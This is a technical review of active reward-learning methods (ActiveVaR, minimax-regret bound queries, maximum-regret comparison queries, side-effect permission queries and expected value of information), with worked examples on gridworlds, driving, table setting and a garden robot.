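The first answer cuts the average regret by three quarters but leaves the VaR unchanged, because 12% is still more than 5%. The learner therefore asks the same question again, and after the second answer the VaR drops to 0. With many candidate rewards the fall is usually more gradual, but the VaR can still stay level for a while as the learner's beliefs improve.

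The choice of $\alpha$ can decide whether the learner asks at all. In the previous section's two-state example, a version of policy entropy leads the learner to ask in $s_1$, where it already knows the best action. ActiveVaR does not ask there, because the regret in $s_1$ is zero under every reward. In $s_0$, the two actions are usually equally good, but whichever one the learner picks, there is a 9% chance that the other is better by 1. The 0.95-VaR in $s_0$ is therefore 1, and the learner asks there. At $\alpha = 0.9$, though, the VaR is 0 in both states, so it gives the learner no reason to prefer one, and with any positive stopping threshold the learner would stop.

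### Harm that no policy can avoid

Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference between risk and policy entropy with a small grid of white, yellow, green and blue cells. The learner doesn't know the reward for each colour. It may start on any white cell, and it has seen one demonstration, which moves from a white cell to a green one. ActiveVaR and the policy-entropy method of Lopes and colleagues both first ask about the white cell in the bottom right corner. Next, the policy-entropy learner asks about another cell next to a blue one, while ActiveVaR asks about a cell next to a yellow one.

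Every route from the cells on the right-hand side crosses blue. Blue may have a very low reward, but the best policy has to cross it too, so it causes no regret. More demonstrations from those cells would not help the learner choose a better route. The jail in the previous section is a more extreme case. No action there changes the outcome, so the learner's regret is zero however low the jail's reward is, and ActiveVaR never queries it.

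Unlike information gain, the score doesn't require predicting the demonstrator's answer. ActiveVaR assumes that an answer will be useful where the risk is high. Brown and colleagues call this a good approximation to their goal of reducing the worst-case regret with as few queries as possible. Bajgar and colleagues showed with a counterexample in 2025 that the approximation can fail, because the regret from a state may come from a choice several steps later.

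### Asking for a critique of the riskiest behaviour

The same score can select critique queries. The learner finds the state with the highest VaR, runs its MAP policy from there for a fixed number of steps, and asks the person to mark the good and bad stretches. It then updates the posterior from these labels as Cui and Niekum do.

Cui and Niekum take their candidate trajectories from the best policies for many different sampled rewards, so the person may see behaviour that the robot would not currently choose. ActiveVaR always shows what the robot would do now, in the state where doing it seems most dangerous. This makes the query easy to explain, and a "good" label directly supports the current policy. A "bad" label is less helpful, because the learner learns that an action is wrong but not which other action is right. An action query in the same state would have supplied the right action.

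### Tests on grids

For action queries, Brown and colleagues used simulated 8 × 8 grids with 48 random continuous features. They drew the true weights at random and scaled them so that their absolute values summed to one. ActiveVaR reduced average regret in fewer queries than random selection or the policy-entropy method. Brown and colleagues do not report how many grids they averaged over.

It is hard to tell from this experiment why ActiveVaR did better, because it differs from policy entropy both in measuring regret and in using a high quantile. None of the tests included a learner that asks where its average regret is highest, so the improvement may come entirely from measuring regret. The tests also didn't compare different values of $\alpha$, although the doorway and staircase suggest that the choice could matter a lot.

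The critique experiment used grids of the same size with the same number of features, and each query was a trajectory of eight steps. Brown and colleagues compared ActiveVaR with Cui and Niekum's information-gain method and with a baseline that ran the MAP policy from a random state. ActiveVaR learned less per query than information gain. It did better than the random baseline, but not by much. Its main advantage was speed:

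| Method | Average time per round |
|---|---|
| MAP policy from a random state | 0.0015 s |
| ActiveVaR | 0.0101 s |
| Information gain (Cui and Niekum) | 865.7 s |

The information-gain method needed more than 14 minutes per query, too long for a person waiting to answer. Brown and colleagues conclude that ActiveVaR requires "three orders of magnitude" less computation, but the ratio of the two methods' times per query is about 86,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude.

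These times probably cover only choosing the query. After each answer, every method also has to sample from a new posterior, which means solving many MDPs. Even the random baseline needs these samples to find its MAP policy, and it could hardly produce them in 1.5 milliseconds. If the reported times exclude sampling, a person would wait longer than a hundredth of a second for ActiveVaR's next question, and the ratio between the methods' total times would be smaller than the ratio between the reported ones.

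The comparison also uses a particularly slow way to calculate information gain. Cui and Niekum's method samples two new posteriors for every action it considers, but a learner can instead use the reward samples it already has. An eight-step critique has only $2^8 = 256$ possible sets of labels, few enough to list. This approach should be much faster and might keep much of the advantage per query. Brown and colleagues did not test it, so their result does not show that information gain is too slow for critiques in general.

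### When random questions are good enough

Brown and colleagues suspected that ActiveVaR's lead over random critiques was small because their grids had dense features and rewards, which made a trajectory from almost anywhere informative. So they built grids with sparse features and rewards and only a few informative starting states. In their example, each coloured cell has a single feature. One colour is good, the others are bad, and only marked cells are legal starting states. Over 10 runs in this grid, ActiveVaR's lead over random queries was much larger.

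On a similar grid with barriers, the learner could start in any state, and Brown and colleagues measured the true regret from the worst starting state, which ActiveVaR aims to reduce. Random queries needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring this regret below 0.01.

The design of both grids favors ActiveVaR, and both tests compared it only with random selection. The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that careful selection helps when a few states account for most of the risk and a random query is likely to miss them. Selecting queries by policy entropy or information gain might have found those states too. Bajgar and colleagues re-tested ActiveVaR against information-gain criteria in 2025, and it roughly matched them on one kind of random grid but did worse than the best of them on another.

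### Driving

The driving test demonstrates the kind of question ActiveVaR asks but does not measure how well the learner drives. In a three-lane simulator, the learner's car moves twice as fast as two other cars and can go left, go right or stay in its lane. The outcome of an action is partly random. The features describe the lane and the distances to the other cars. The researchers drove the car with a keyboard, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

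Brown and colleagues then sampled random states and looked at those with the highest 0.95-VaR after 5, 10 and 20 steps of demonstration. As the demonstrations grew longer, the riskiest states were increasingly rare situations and corner cases that the driving had not covered, as one would hope from a risk-aware learner. But they could not calculate the regret because there was no true reward, and they did not run another method for comparison.

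### Setting a table

The last task in the 2018 paper is the vase on the table. The reward for placing an object at position $x$ is a weighted sum of smooth bumps:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - c_i\|^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Each bump has a centre $c_i$ and fades with distance, falling to 37% of its height at a distance of $\sigma_i$. A positive weight attracts the object and a negative weight repels it. There is one bump on every object already on the table and nine more at evenly spaced fixed points. The learner can therefore represent a preference for a place relative to the cup or for a fixed place such as the centre.

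A query is a new layout, which the robot generates by moving one of the objects at random. "Where would you put the vase now?" For each possible layout, the robot finds the best position under its most probable reward, $x_{\text{MAP}}$, and the best position under each sampled reward, $x_i$. The sum of bumps can have several peaks, so the robot searches uphill from several random starting points. It then measures risk by distance in place of regret:

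$$\text{Loss}_i = \|x_i - x_{\text{MAP}}\|$$

As before, the robot sorts the losses, takes the 0.95-quantile, and asks about the layout where that quantile is highest. Suppose 16 of 20 sampled rewards agree with the most probable one that the vase belongs in the centre, and the other four favour a spot beside the cup, 40 cm away. The 0.95-quantile is then the 19th smallest distance, which is 40 cm. If the cup stood next to the centre, all 20 distances would be small and the robot would learn little by asking.

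Distance is easy for people to understand, and someone setting a table can say that an error of 5 cm is acceptable. But distance does not reflect how bad an error is. A vase 10 cm out of place counts the same whether it is on an empty stretch of table or on top of a plate.

Brown and colleagues tested ActiveVaR on two tasks. In one, a robot had to put a vase in the centre of a table without placing it on any of the four other objects there. In the other, it had to put a spoon in a bowl on a table with six distracting objects. For each query, ActiveVaR picked the riskiest of 50 random layouts, while the baseline picked a layout at random. They measured the placement error on 200 random test layouts as the robot received up to 10 demonstrations, and averaged the results over 100 trials. ActiveVaR had a lower mean error in both tasks. The 0.95-VaR also stayed above the actual worst error and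 came closer to it with more demonstrations, which makes it useful for deciding when to stop asking for them.

Brown and colleagues wrote a reward for each task and generated synthetic demonstrations from it, so they didn't have to move real objects for every query. They then tested the learned weights on a physical robot in several layouts. These tests showed that the robot could act on the learned reward, but not that people would give such consistent demonstrations. A person might put the vase slightly off-centre because of a stain on the tablecloth or for no reason.

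Brown and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method outperforms standard active IRL methods on gridworlds, simulated driving and table setting. Only the gridworld experiments compared it with another active method, and in the gridworld experiment that used critiques, the other method learned more per query.

### Beyond small problems

ActiveVaR's query selection is fast, but sampling the posterior with the usual random walk is slow, which limits the method to small problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the walk with a neural network that learns an approximate posterior. For each state and action, the network produces a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$. It also estimates how strongly the values of different states and actions vary together. The reward then follows from these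 values in one step:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

If an action is worth 10 in total, the best action in the next state is also worth 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the immediate reward must be 1. Calculating a reward from the values requires no planning, whereas calculating the values from a reward requires solving the whole task.

The team used this posterior to run ActiveVaR on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with continuous states. The learner started with one full demonstration. For each query, it chose one of 100 candidate states, and the demonstrator showed 10 steps of behaviour from there. Averaged over 10 runs, ActiveVaR and choosing queries by information gain about the reward both did much better than random queries, the only other method tested. This is good evidence that ActiveVaR can work outside small grids, although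 it comes from a single task.

The candidate states came from expert data, which may have made the test less demanding for a risk-aware method. A skilled pilot seldom lets the spacecraft tumble, so the states the learner could ask about probably included few of those in which a bad policy would do the most damage.

VaR also depends on the tail of the posterior, where the approximation seems to be less accurate. The team compared the approximation with a slower reference sampling method on 100 small grids. Policies optimised for the average case were almost as good with the approximate posterior as with the reference. Policies optimised for the worst 10% of cases fell further behind, which they take as a sign of this lower accuracy.

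## How can questions be chosen to limit the worst-case regret?

VaR ignores the most extreme cases and requires a posterior over rewards. In a stricter approach that needs no probabilities, the learner keeps the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all reward functions that fit its evidence and judges a policy by its worst case in that set. "Worst case" has two common definitions, which can lead to different policies and different questions.

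### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin criterion picks the policy with the highest guaranteed value:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} V_R^{\pi}$$

Minimax regret compares policies by their maximum regret, which is the most a policy could lose against the best policy for the same reward:

$$\text{MR}(\pi) = \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \left(V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{MMR}(\mathcal{R}) = \min_{\pi}\, \text{MR}(\pi)$$

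Suppose the learner has to choose between option a, worth 4 to 5, and option b, worth 3 to 10.

| Choice | Lowest value | Case with the most regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | a is worth 4 and b is worth 10 | 6 |
| b | 3 | a is worth 5 and b is worth 3 | 2 |

Maximin picks a because its worst-case reward is 4, while b's is 3. Minimax regret picks b because the learner would miss out on at most 2, compared with up to 6 under a.

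A learner can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it picks b with probability 0.75, its expected regret is at most 1.5 in either of the two bad cases ($0.25 \times 6 = 0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$). This is an average over the random draw, so a learner that draws a could still have a regret of 6.

### Which question can settle the choice

The learner can now ask one question before it chooses, either whether b is worth at least 6.5 or whether a is worth at least 4.5. Each threshold is the midpoint of the corresponding range.

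| Question | Answer | Best single choice afterwards | Its maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is b worth at least 6.5? | Yes | b | 0 |
| Is b worth at least 6.5? | No | b | 2 |
| Is a worth at least 4.5? | Yes | b | 2 |
| Is a worth at least 4.5? | No | b | 1.5 |

A "yes" to the question about b would settle the choice in favor of b, since a is worth at most 5. No question about a could settle the choice. Even if the learner knew a's exact value, b could still be worth only 3, so choosing b would have a worst-case regret of at least 1, and choosing a would have a higher one.

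After a "no" about *b*, the learner can ask again at the new midpoint, 4.75. A "yes" would reduce the maximum regret of *b* to 0.25, while after a "no", *a* would be the better choice, with a maximum regret of 0.75.

In this example, the useful question happens to be the one about the wider range. If we added an option c worth between −20 and 2, it would have by far the widest range, but it could never beat a, so no answer about c could affect the choice.

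### A game against an adversary

In a sequential task, the learner chooses among policies, each of which collects many rewards. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) shows how to compute minimax regret in this setting and use it to select queries. The set $\mathcal{R}$ can come from bounds an expert gives in advance, from earlier answers, or from demonstrations, as long as the learner can write what it knows as linear constraints on the rewards.

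They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies. The number $f(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ on average, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then a simple sum:

$$V_R^{f} = \sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Minimax regret can be described as a game. The learner picks a policy $f$, and an imaginary adversary then picks a reward from $\mathcal{R}$ and a rival policy $g$ to maximize $g$'s lead over $f$ under that reward. The learner's goal is to choose $f$ to make this maximum lead as small as possible.

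Ordinary planning methods, which work backwards one step at a time, don't apply to this game. The reward has to stay the same throughout, but these methods would let the adversary choose a new reward at each step. The adversary would then be too powerful, because the same room could be valuable on one visit and worthless on the next.

There are also infinitely many pairs of reward and rival policy to guard against. Regan and Boutilier deal with them by constraint generation, which builds up a short list of the pairs that matter:

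1. Start with a list of pairs, which may be empty.
2. Find the policy whose maximum regret against the pairs on the list is smallest.
3. Search all of $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward and rival that give this policy its largest regret.
4. If this regret is no larger than the figure from step 2, stop. Otherwise add the pair to the list and go back to step 2.

With options a and b, this takes three rounds if the learner starts with a:

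| Round | Learner's policy | Regret against the list | Adversary's best reply | Regret against the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always a | – | a = 4, b = 10, rival picks b | 6 |
| 2 | Always b | 0 | a = 5, b = 3, rival picks a | 2 |
| 3 | b with probability 0.75 | 1.5 | Nothing worse than the list | 1.5 |

Step 2 is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Step 3 is a mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, and it takes so long to solve that the exact method is limited to small tasks. Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the figures from steps 2 and 3 shrinks quickly in the early rounds, so a learner that needs only a rough answer can stop early. They also tried an approximation that drops the yes-or-no requirement. On random tasks, its error in the minimax regret was well under 10% on average and did not grow with the number of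 states.

But any error in the approximation makes it too low. This matters little for selecting queries, but a learner that relied on the approximation as a guarantee could underestimate its worst case. Running the exact version of step 3 once on the final policy would be safer.

### Two rules for choosing bound queries

The queries are bound queries of the form "Is $R(s,a)$ at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint of the current range for $R(s,a)$, so each answer halves that range. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing the question as a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery.

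They compare two rules for choosing the state and action to ask about. The first, "halve largest gap", picks the reward with the widest range $\Delta(s,a)$. The "current solution" rule multiplies each range by how often the learner's policy or the adversary's rival policy would collect that reward:

$$\max\{\, f(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a),\;\; g(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a) \,\}$$

With options a, b and c, a learner using "halve largest gap" asks about c. Under "current solution", c scores 0 because neither the learner nor the adversary would ever pick it. Option a scores at most 1 and b scores at least 5.25, so the learner asks about b.

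Choosing questions by how much information they give about the reward would not favor the question about b either. If the learner considered all values in each range equally likely and trusted the answers, every midpoint question, including the one about c, would provide exactly 1 bit.

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. With "current solution", the learner reduced its minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 queries on average. It then had a provably optimal policy, although the ranges of the rewards still added up to 67.8% of their original length. "Halve largest gap" narrowed the ranges to 15.6% of their original length by the end, but reduced regret more slowly.

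Under "current solution", most rewards never came up in a query, while a few came up as many as eight times. The true regret was close to zero after fewer than 50 queries, and the remaining queries mainly proved that the policy was good.

Regan and Boutilier also ran both rules with maximin policies in place of minimax-regret policies. The maximin policies had much higher true regret. Except at the very start, they also had a lower guaranteed value than the minimax-regret policies chosen with "current solution", even though maximin maximises guaranteed value. The researchers attribute this to the queries, because those based on minimax regret removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

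A second test used a computing problem in which a controller divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes, giving 90 states and 10 actions. The unknown rewards describe how useful each allocation is to each server, and a server must run a computationally intensive simulation to answer a question about them. With the "current solution" rule, regret fell almost to zero within 200 queries. On average, the queries covered about 106.5 of the 900 state-action combinations, or 12%, compared with 68% when the same rule used maximin policies. The approximate regret calculation took under 3 seconds per query.

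The structure of the task helped a great deal here. For example, the controller used the fact that more resource never makes a server worse off, so a single answer could narrow several ranges at once. The 12% figure should therefore not be expected in tasks with unrelated rewards.

### Wrong answers and new tasks

All these simulated answers were correct, and the method depends on that. If someone mistakenly answers "yes" to "Is b worth at least 6.5?" when b is really worth 3, the learner will calculate that its regret is zero when it may be 2. Regan and Boutilier allow the answer "I'm not sure", which they take to mean that the reward is close to the number in the question, but they leave mistaken answers to future work.

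People's answers do not always fit the weights learned from their earlier answers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible outcomes of a system for allocating donor hearts. After about 40 comparisons per person, the learned weights predicted 75.8% of that person's next ten answers, or 80% excluding comparisons that people called too close to decide. Some of the wrong predictions may come from preferences that no weighted sum can express, and others from careless answers. A method that treats every answer as certain would go wrong in either case.

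A low minimax regret also applies only to the task the learner computed it for. The remaining 67.8% of the uncertainty was harmless because no good policy depended on it. If someone opened a new door or changed the penalty for a move, some of the rewards that are still uncertain could start to matter, and the learner would have to recompute its regret and probably ask more questions.

Because the supply of hearts and the possible allocation policies will change, Zilberstein and colleagues try to avoid this problem by learning the weights accurately enough to reuse. In simulations with six weights and 20 simulated people, their method needed fewer queries to reach a given accuracy than a minimax-regret method that Boutilier and colleagues published in 2004. This comparison is fair for learning weights, but it does not show that minimax regret needs more queries for its intended purpose, finding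 a good policy for one task.

Who picks the questions also affects how often a worst-case guarantee can be given. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping agent that asks which of two product features matters more to the buyer. It then computes the worst-case regret of each purchase over all the preferences that fit the answer, and accepts a purchase if this is at most 0.05. After one neutral question, 34 of 40 test cases met this standard. After one question chosen to serve a sponsor's interest, only 16 did. The guarantee was equally valid in both conditions if the buyer answered honestly, but after a targeted question, the preferences that still fitted the answer more often favoured different purchases, so no single purchase stayed within 0.05 of the best under all of them. Asking a neutral follow-up question in those cases reduced the average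 regret to 0.0008, the same as asking the neutral question at the start.

### Comparing paths that could each be a bad mistake

Each bound query concerns a single reward. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, apply worst-case reasoning to comparison queries. A robot shows a person two paths, each the best for one candidate set of weights. It picks the pair for which mistaking one set of weights for the other would cause the most regret, so that each path does badly if the other's weights are the true ones.

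Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be two candidate sets of weights, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ the best paths for them, and $c(\xi, w)$ the cost of a path. The score of the pair is

$$P(w_1 \mid D)\, P(w_2 \mid D) \left[\frac{c(\xi_1, w_2)}{c(\xi_2, w_2)} + \frac{c(\xi_2, w_1)}{c(\xi_1, w_1)}\right]$$

Regret here is a ratio. A value of 3 means that the path costs three times as much as the best one. Suppose a delivery robot has three candidate descriptions of its user, and each of three routes is best for one of them:

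| Route | Cost for a hurried user | Cost for a balanced user | Cost for a cautious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Middle | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Long | 30 | 20 | 10 |

If the three are equally likely, the robot shows the short and long routes. The short route's cost is 4 times the minimum for a cautious user, and the long route's cost is 3 times the minimum for a hurried user. The bracketed sum is 7 for this pair, compared with about 3.3 for the short and middle routes and 2.9 for the middle and long routes.

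The probabilities can change this choice. If the user is hurried with probability 0.5, balanced with 0.45 and cautious with 0.05, the score of the short and long pair drops to 0.175, while the short and middle pair scores 0.74. The robot now asks about the more likely confusion. The method is therefore no longer strictly worst-case and, much like VaR, can ignore an unlikely mistake with very high regret.

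The example also shows how maximum regret differs from minimax regret. The middle route's cost is at most 1.2 times the minimum for any user. A learner that computed minimax regret would find this nearly harmless compromise and might not ask a question. The pairwise score measures how far apart the candidates are, which can greatly overstate the robot's actual risk.

Another weakness of the formula, taken literally, is that the bracketed term is still 2 for two identical paths, because the ratio is 1 when there is no regret. If one set of weights is very likely, pairing it with itself can produce the highest score. For the driving tests, Wilde and colleagues used a version of regret that is zero for identical paths. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, a follow-up by Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), measures regret as a difference, which is also zero for identical paths.

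### Tests against information gain

Wilde and colleagues compared their method with the information-gain method that Bıyık and colleagues had published the year before, using three tasks. In the first, a car shares a three-lane road with another car, and the cost depends on four features. The second adds further features, such as acceleration and distance travelled, to the same scene. In the third, a mobile robot crosses a building in which the user has marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable for robot traffic. Each test had 10 queries and 200 repetitions with noisily rational simulated users.

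The main measure was the path error, the extra cost of the learned path as a share of the minimum.

| Task | Maximum regret | Information gain | Correct answers: maximum regret | Correct answers: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | Lower error from query 2 to 8 | Slightly lower error at the end | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Driving, more features | Close to 0 after 8 queries | Median about 0.05 after 10, little progress after 6 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
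| Mobile robot | Zero in nearly all runs after 5 queries | Median 0 after 8, but mean still about 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On the simple driving task, the two methods performed about equally well, although information gain learned the weights more accurately. On the two larger tasks, maximum regret found better paths without learning the weights any more accurately. This supports Wilde and colleagues' argument that many different weights lead to the same path and that distinguishing between them wastes questions.

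The rates of correct answers are the average probability that the simulated user picks the path with the lower true cost. Maximum regret produced easier questions than information gain, even though only information gain explicitly accounts for a question's difficulty. This is because two paths usually differ a lot in cost when wrongly choosing either one would be a bad mistake. The rates come from the noisily rational model, which assumes that large differences in cost are easy to judge. A real passenger might find two very different drives hard to compare if one is faster and the other smoother.

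The methods also searched different sets of paths. On the driving tasks, information gain used 500,000 random pairs, and maximum regret used 40,000 pairs of optimal paths. Wilde and colleagues report that using the optimal paths for information gain did not change the results. On the mobile-robot task, random paths worked so poorly for information gain that both methods used the same small set of optimal paths.

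Path error is close to the quantity that maximum regret tries to reduce, so the measure may favour the method. To check the measure, the team tested how well it predicts behaviour in new situations. They generated 40 sets of true weights and 200 estimates of each, then moved the other car to five new starting positions. On the simple driving task, path error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original scene, but 0.28 with error in the weights. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

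On the mobile-robot task, neither measure was predictive. A new start and goal took the robot through different areas, and a preference about one area does not help predict a preference about another. Like a learner with low minimax regret whose environment has changed, the robot has learned enough for one trip but has to ask again for the next.

No people took part in the 2020 tests. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues later ran two user studies, but mainly to test a new kind of answer, in which the person moves a slider to show how strongly they prefer one path. The robot chooses the pairs of paths by maximum regret or by information gain. If the answers are exact, a slider left between its two ends gives the robot an equation for the weights, while a plain choice gives only an inequality, so for the same queries the worst-case error is never larger with the slider than with plain choices. *Learning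 Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes a practical advantage of using maximum regret here, which is that the robot can score a query without summing over all possible slider positions. But the robot needs the optimal path for every candidate set of weights.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

Sometimes the learner knows its goal and is unsure only about what it may disturb on the way. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and some also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. The user cares about some of these changes but has not listed them all.

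The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups: free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. This worst-case rule applies to the robot's actions whichever questions it asks.

Most unknown features are not worth a question. The robot first finds the policies that would be best under some combination of permissions, and it needs to ask only about the features these policies change. In the example, a third box and another door drop out because no such policy touches them. The robot then looks for the best single query about at most $k$ features. For a query $q$, the maximum regret is

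$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{\pi'} \left( V^{\pi'} - V^{\text{safe}}\big(q \cap \Phi(\pi')\big) \right)$$

where $\Phi(\pi')$ is the set of unknown features that $\pi'$ changes, at most $k$ of them, and $V^{\text{safe}}(X)$ is the value of the best policy that changes nothing beyond the free features and those in $X$. An imaginary adversary picks a policy $\pi'$ that turns out to be acceptable, and the robot regrets every feature of $\pi'$ that it forgot to ask about.

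Suppose the routes to the switch have these lengths, and the robot wants to take as few steps as possible:

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 5 |
| Past the first box | First box, door | 8 |
| Past the second box | Second box, door | 9 |
| Around the boxes | Door | 12 |
| Long detour | None | 20 |

With $k = 2$, the robot could ask about the first box and the door. If it was free to dirty only the carpet, it would take the detour and lose 15 steps. If it asks about the carpet and the door instead, the worst case is that the door and the first box are free and the carpet is locked. The robot then walks around the boxes in 12 steps when it could have taken 8, a regret of 4. Every other pair has a maximum regret of at least 12, so the carpet and the door are the best query.

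Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the query with the lowest maximum regret, and describe ways to rule out many candidates without evaluating them. They tested it on 6 × 6 grids with 10 carpets over 1,500 trials, against random queries and a greedy method that adds features for one promising policy at a time. For small $k$ the greedy method was often just as good, but it can use the whole query on the two carpets of the fastest route when it would be better to ask about one of those and a carpet elsewhere. The new algorithm's lead was largest when queries had four features and ten features were relevant. All methods did well when the robot could ask about nearly everything.

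A poor query can't make this robot less safe, because it starts with a policy that changes nothing it lacks permission to change. Faster approximations of the algorithm only make the questions less useful. In the reward-based methods, the learner acts on its best guess, so a badly chosen question can leave a harmful guess in place. The drawback of this robot's caution is that it takes the detour until it gets permission, even if nobody minds a dirty carpet.

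### When no safe policy is known

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider the case where every route to the switch changes something the robot doesn't know it may change. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has permission for a whole route or can prove that no acceptable route exists. The method aims to ask as few questions as possible on average, so it now needs the probability that each feature is free to change. It addresses the worst case only by forbidding the robot to change anything without permission.

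In their small example there are two routes. One changes features 1 and 2, the other features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and the others with 0.6 each. An obvious strategy is to pick the route most likely to be acceptable and ask about its likeliest feature, which means starting with feature 2. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 takes only 1.7. Half the time it is locked, both routes are out, and the robot can stop after a single question. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and then about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked:

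$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4 \times 1) = 1.7$$

To find such questions in larger problems, the robot keeps two lists. One contains the features that each route would change. If every route on it includes a locked feature, there is no safe policy. The other contains the smallest sets of features that would block all routes if they were locked, here {1} and {2, 3}. If every one of these sets includes a free feature, a safe policy exists. The score of a feature is the expected share of the two lists that an answer would settle:

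$$h(\phi) = P(\phi \text{ free}) \times \text{share of blocking sets with } \phi \;+\; P(\phi \text{ locked}) \times \text{share of routes with } \phi$$

Feature 1 scores $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$, and features 2 and 3 score 0.5 each, so the robot starts with feature 1.

This score can lead to a slow order of questions when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. Both routes are then probably blocked, and the quickest way to prove it is to ask about features 2 and 3 first, which takes 2.09 questions on average. The score leads the robot to start with feature 1 instead, which takes 2.71. A second score, which also estimates how likely a safe policy is to exist, produces the quicker order.

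On 6 × 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, choosing questions by either score required nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than using either score. Simpler strategies, such as asking about the route most likely to be acceptable, did worse overall but were competitive when nearly all features were likely to be free or nearly all were likely to be locked. Once the robot has found a safe policy, it can use the 2018 method to look for a better one.

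Both methods assume that the user's answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. Someone who objects to the robot moving one box probably objects to it moving another, so a robot that ignores this connection may ask unnecessary questions.

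## When do risk and information criteria choose different questions, and can they be combined?

A garden robot can ask its owner one question before it starts watering. Question A is whether to water the roses or the tomatoes first. The robot considers both answers equally likely, and a wrong guess reduces the reward by 1. Question B is whether it may cut across the lawn. If the lawn is established, the shortcut increases the reward by 1. If the owner has just sown it, crossing damages it and reduces the reward by 50. The robot puts the probability of a new lawn at 0.06. The answers to the two questions are independent, and the owner answers correctly.

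An answer to A removes 1 bit of uncertainty. An answer to B removes only

$$-0.06\log_2 0.06 - 0.94\log_2 0.94 \approx 0.33 \text{ bits,}$$

because the robot is already fairly sure of it. A robot that maximises information gain therefore asks about the plants.

ActiveVaR evaluates the MAP policy, which crosses the lawn because an established lawn is more probable. This policy has a 6% chance of a regret of 50. Since 6% is more than 5%, the 0.95-VaR is 50 for the lawn, compared with 1 for the order of the plants, so the robot asks about the lawn.

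If the probability of a new lawn is instead 0.04, the damage lies entirely within the worst 5% of cases, which VaR excludes, so the VaR of crossing drops from 50 to 0 and the robot asks about the plants. CVaR changes much less. It is the average over the worst 5% of cases, which consist of the 4% with damage and another 1% with no regret, so it is $0.04 \times 50 / 0.05 = 40$.

| Criterion | A: which plants first? | B: new lawn with probability 0.06 | B: new lawn with probability 0.04 |
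|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.95-VaR of the MAP policy | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.95-CVaR of the MAP policy | 1 | 50 | 40 |
| Expected value of information | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

VaR also depends on the policy the robot would follow. If it already plans to go round the lawn, its only regret is the 1 it would probably have saved by crossing. The VaR and the CVaR are then 1 for both questions, so the robot can't use either measure to choose between them.

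### The expected value of an answer

The last row of the table measures how much better the robot expects to do after hearing the answer:

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{R \mid D,q,y}\, V_R^\pi\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{R \mid D}\, V_R^\pi$$

The first term is the value of the best policy after the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of the policy that is currently best on average. EVOI is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer.

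At a probability of 0.06, crossing the lawn is worth $0.94 - 0.06 \times 50 = -2.06$ on average, so the robot goes round. With an answer to B, it could cross safely 94% of the time and save 1 each time, an expected improvement of 0.94. An answer to A prevents a wrong guess half the time, which is worth 0.5. At 0.04 the robot still goes round, and B is worth 0.96. It therefore asks about the lawn in both cases, although it would not have damaged the lawn without asking. If it followed the MAP policy before and after the answer, B would be worth 3 at a probability of 0.06 and 2 at 0.04, mostly because the answer would prevent damage.

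EVOI and CVaR select different questions when harm is very rare. If the probability of harm is 0.005, crossing is the better choice on average. An answer to B would prevent an expected loss of 0.25, which is half the value of an answer to A, so EVOI selects A. The CVaR of crossing is still 5, so a robot using CVaR asks B, the question about the lawn. The right question depends on how much average performance the owner would give up to avoid a rare disaster.

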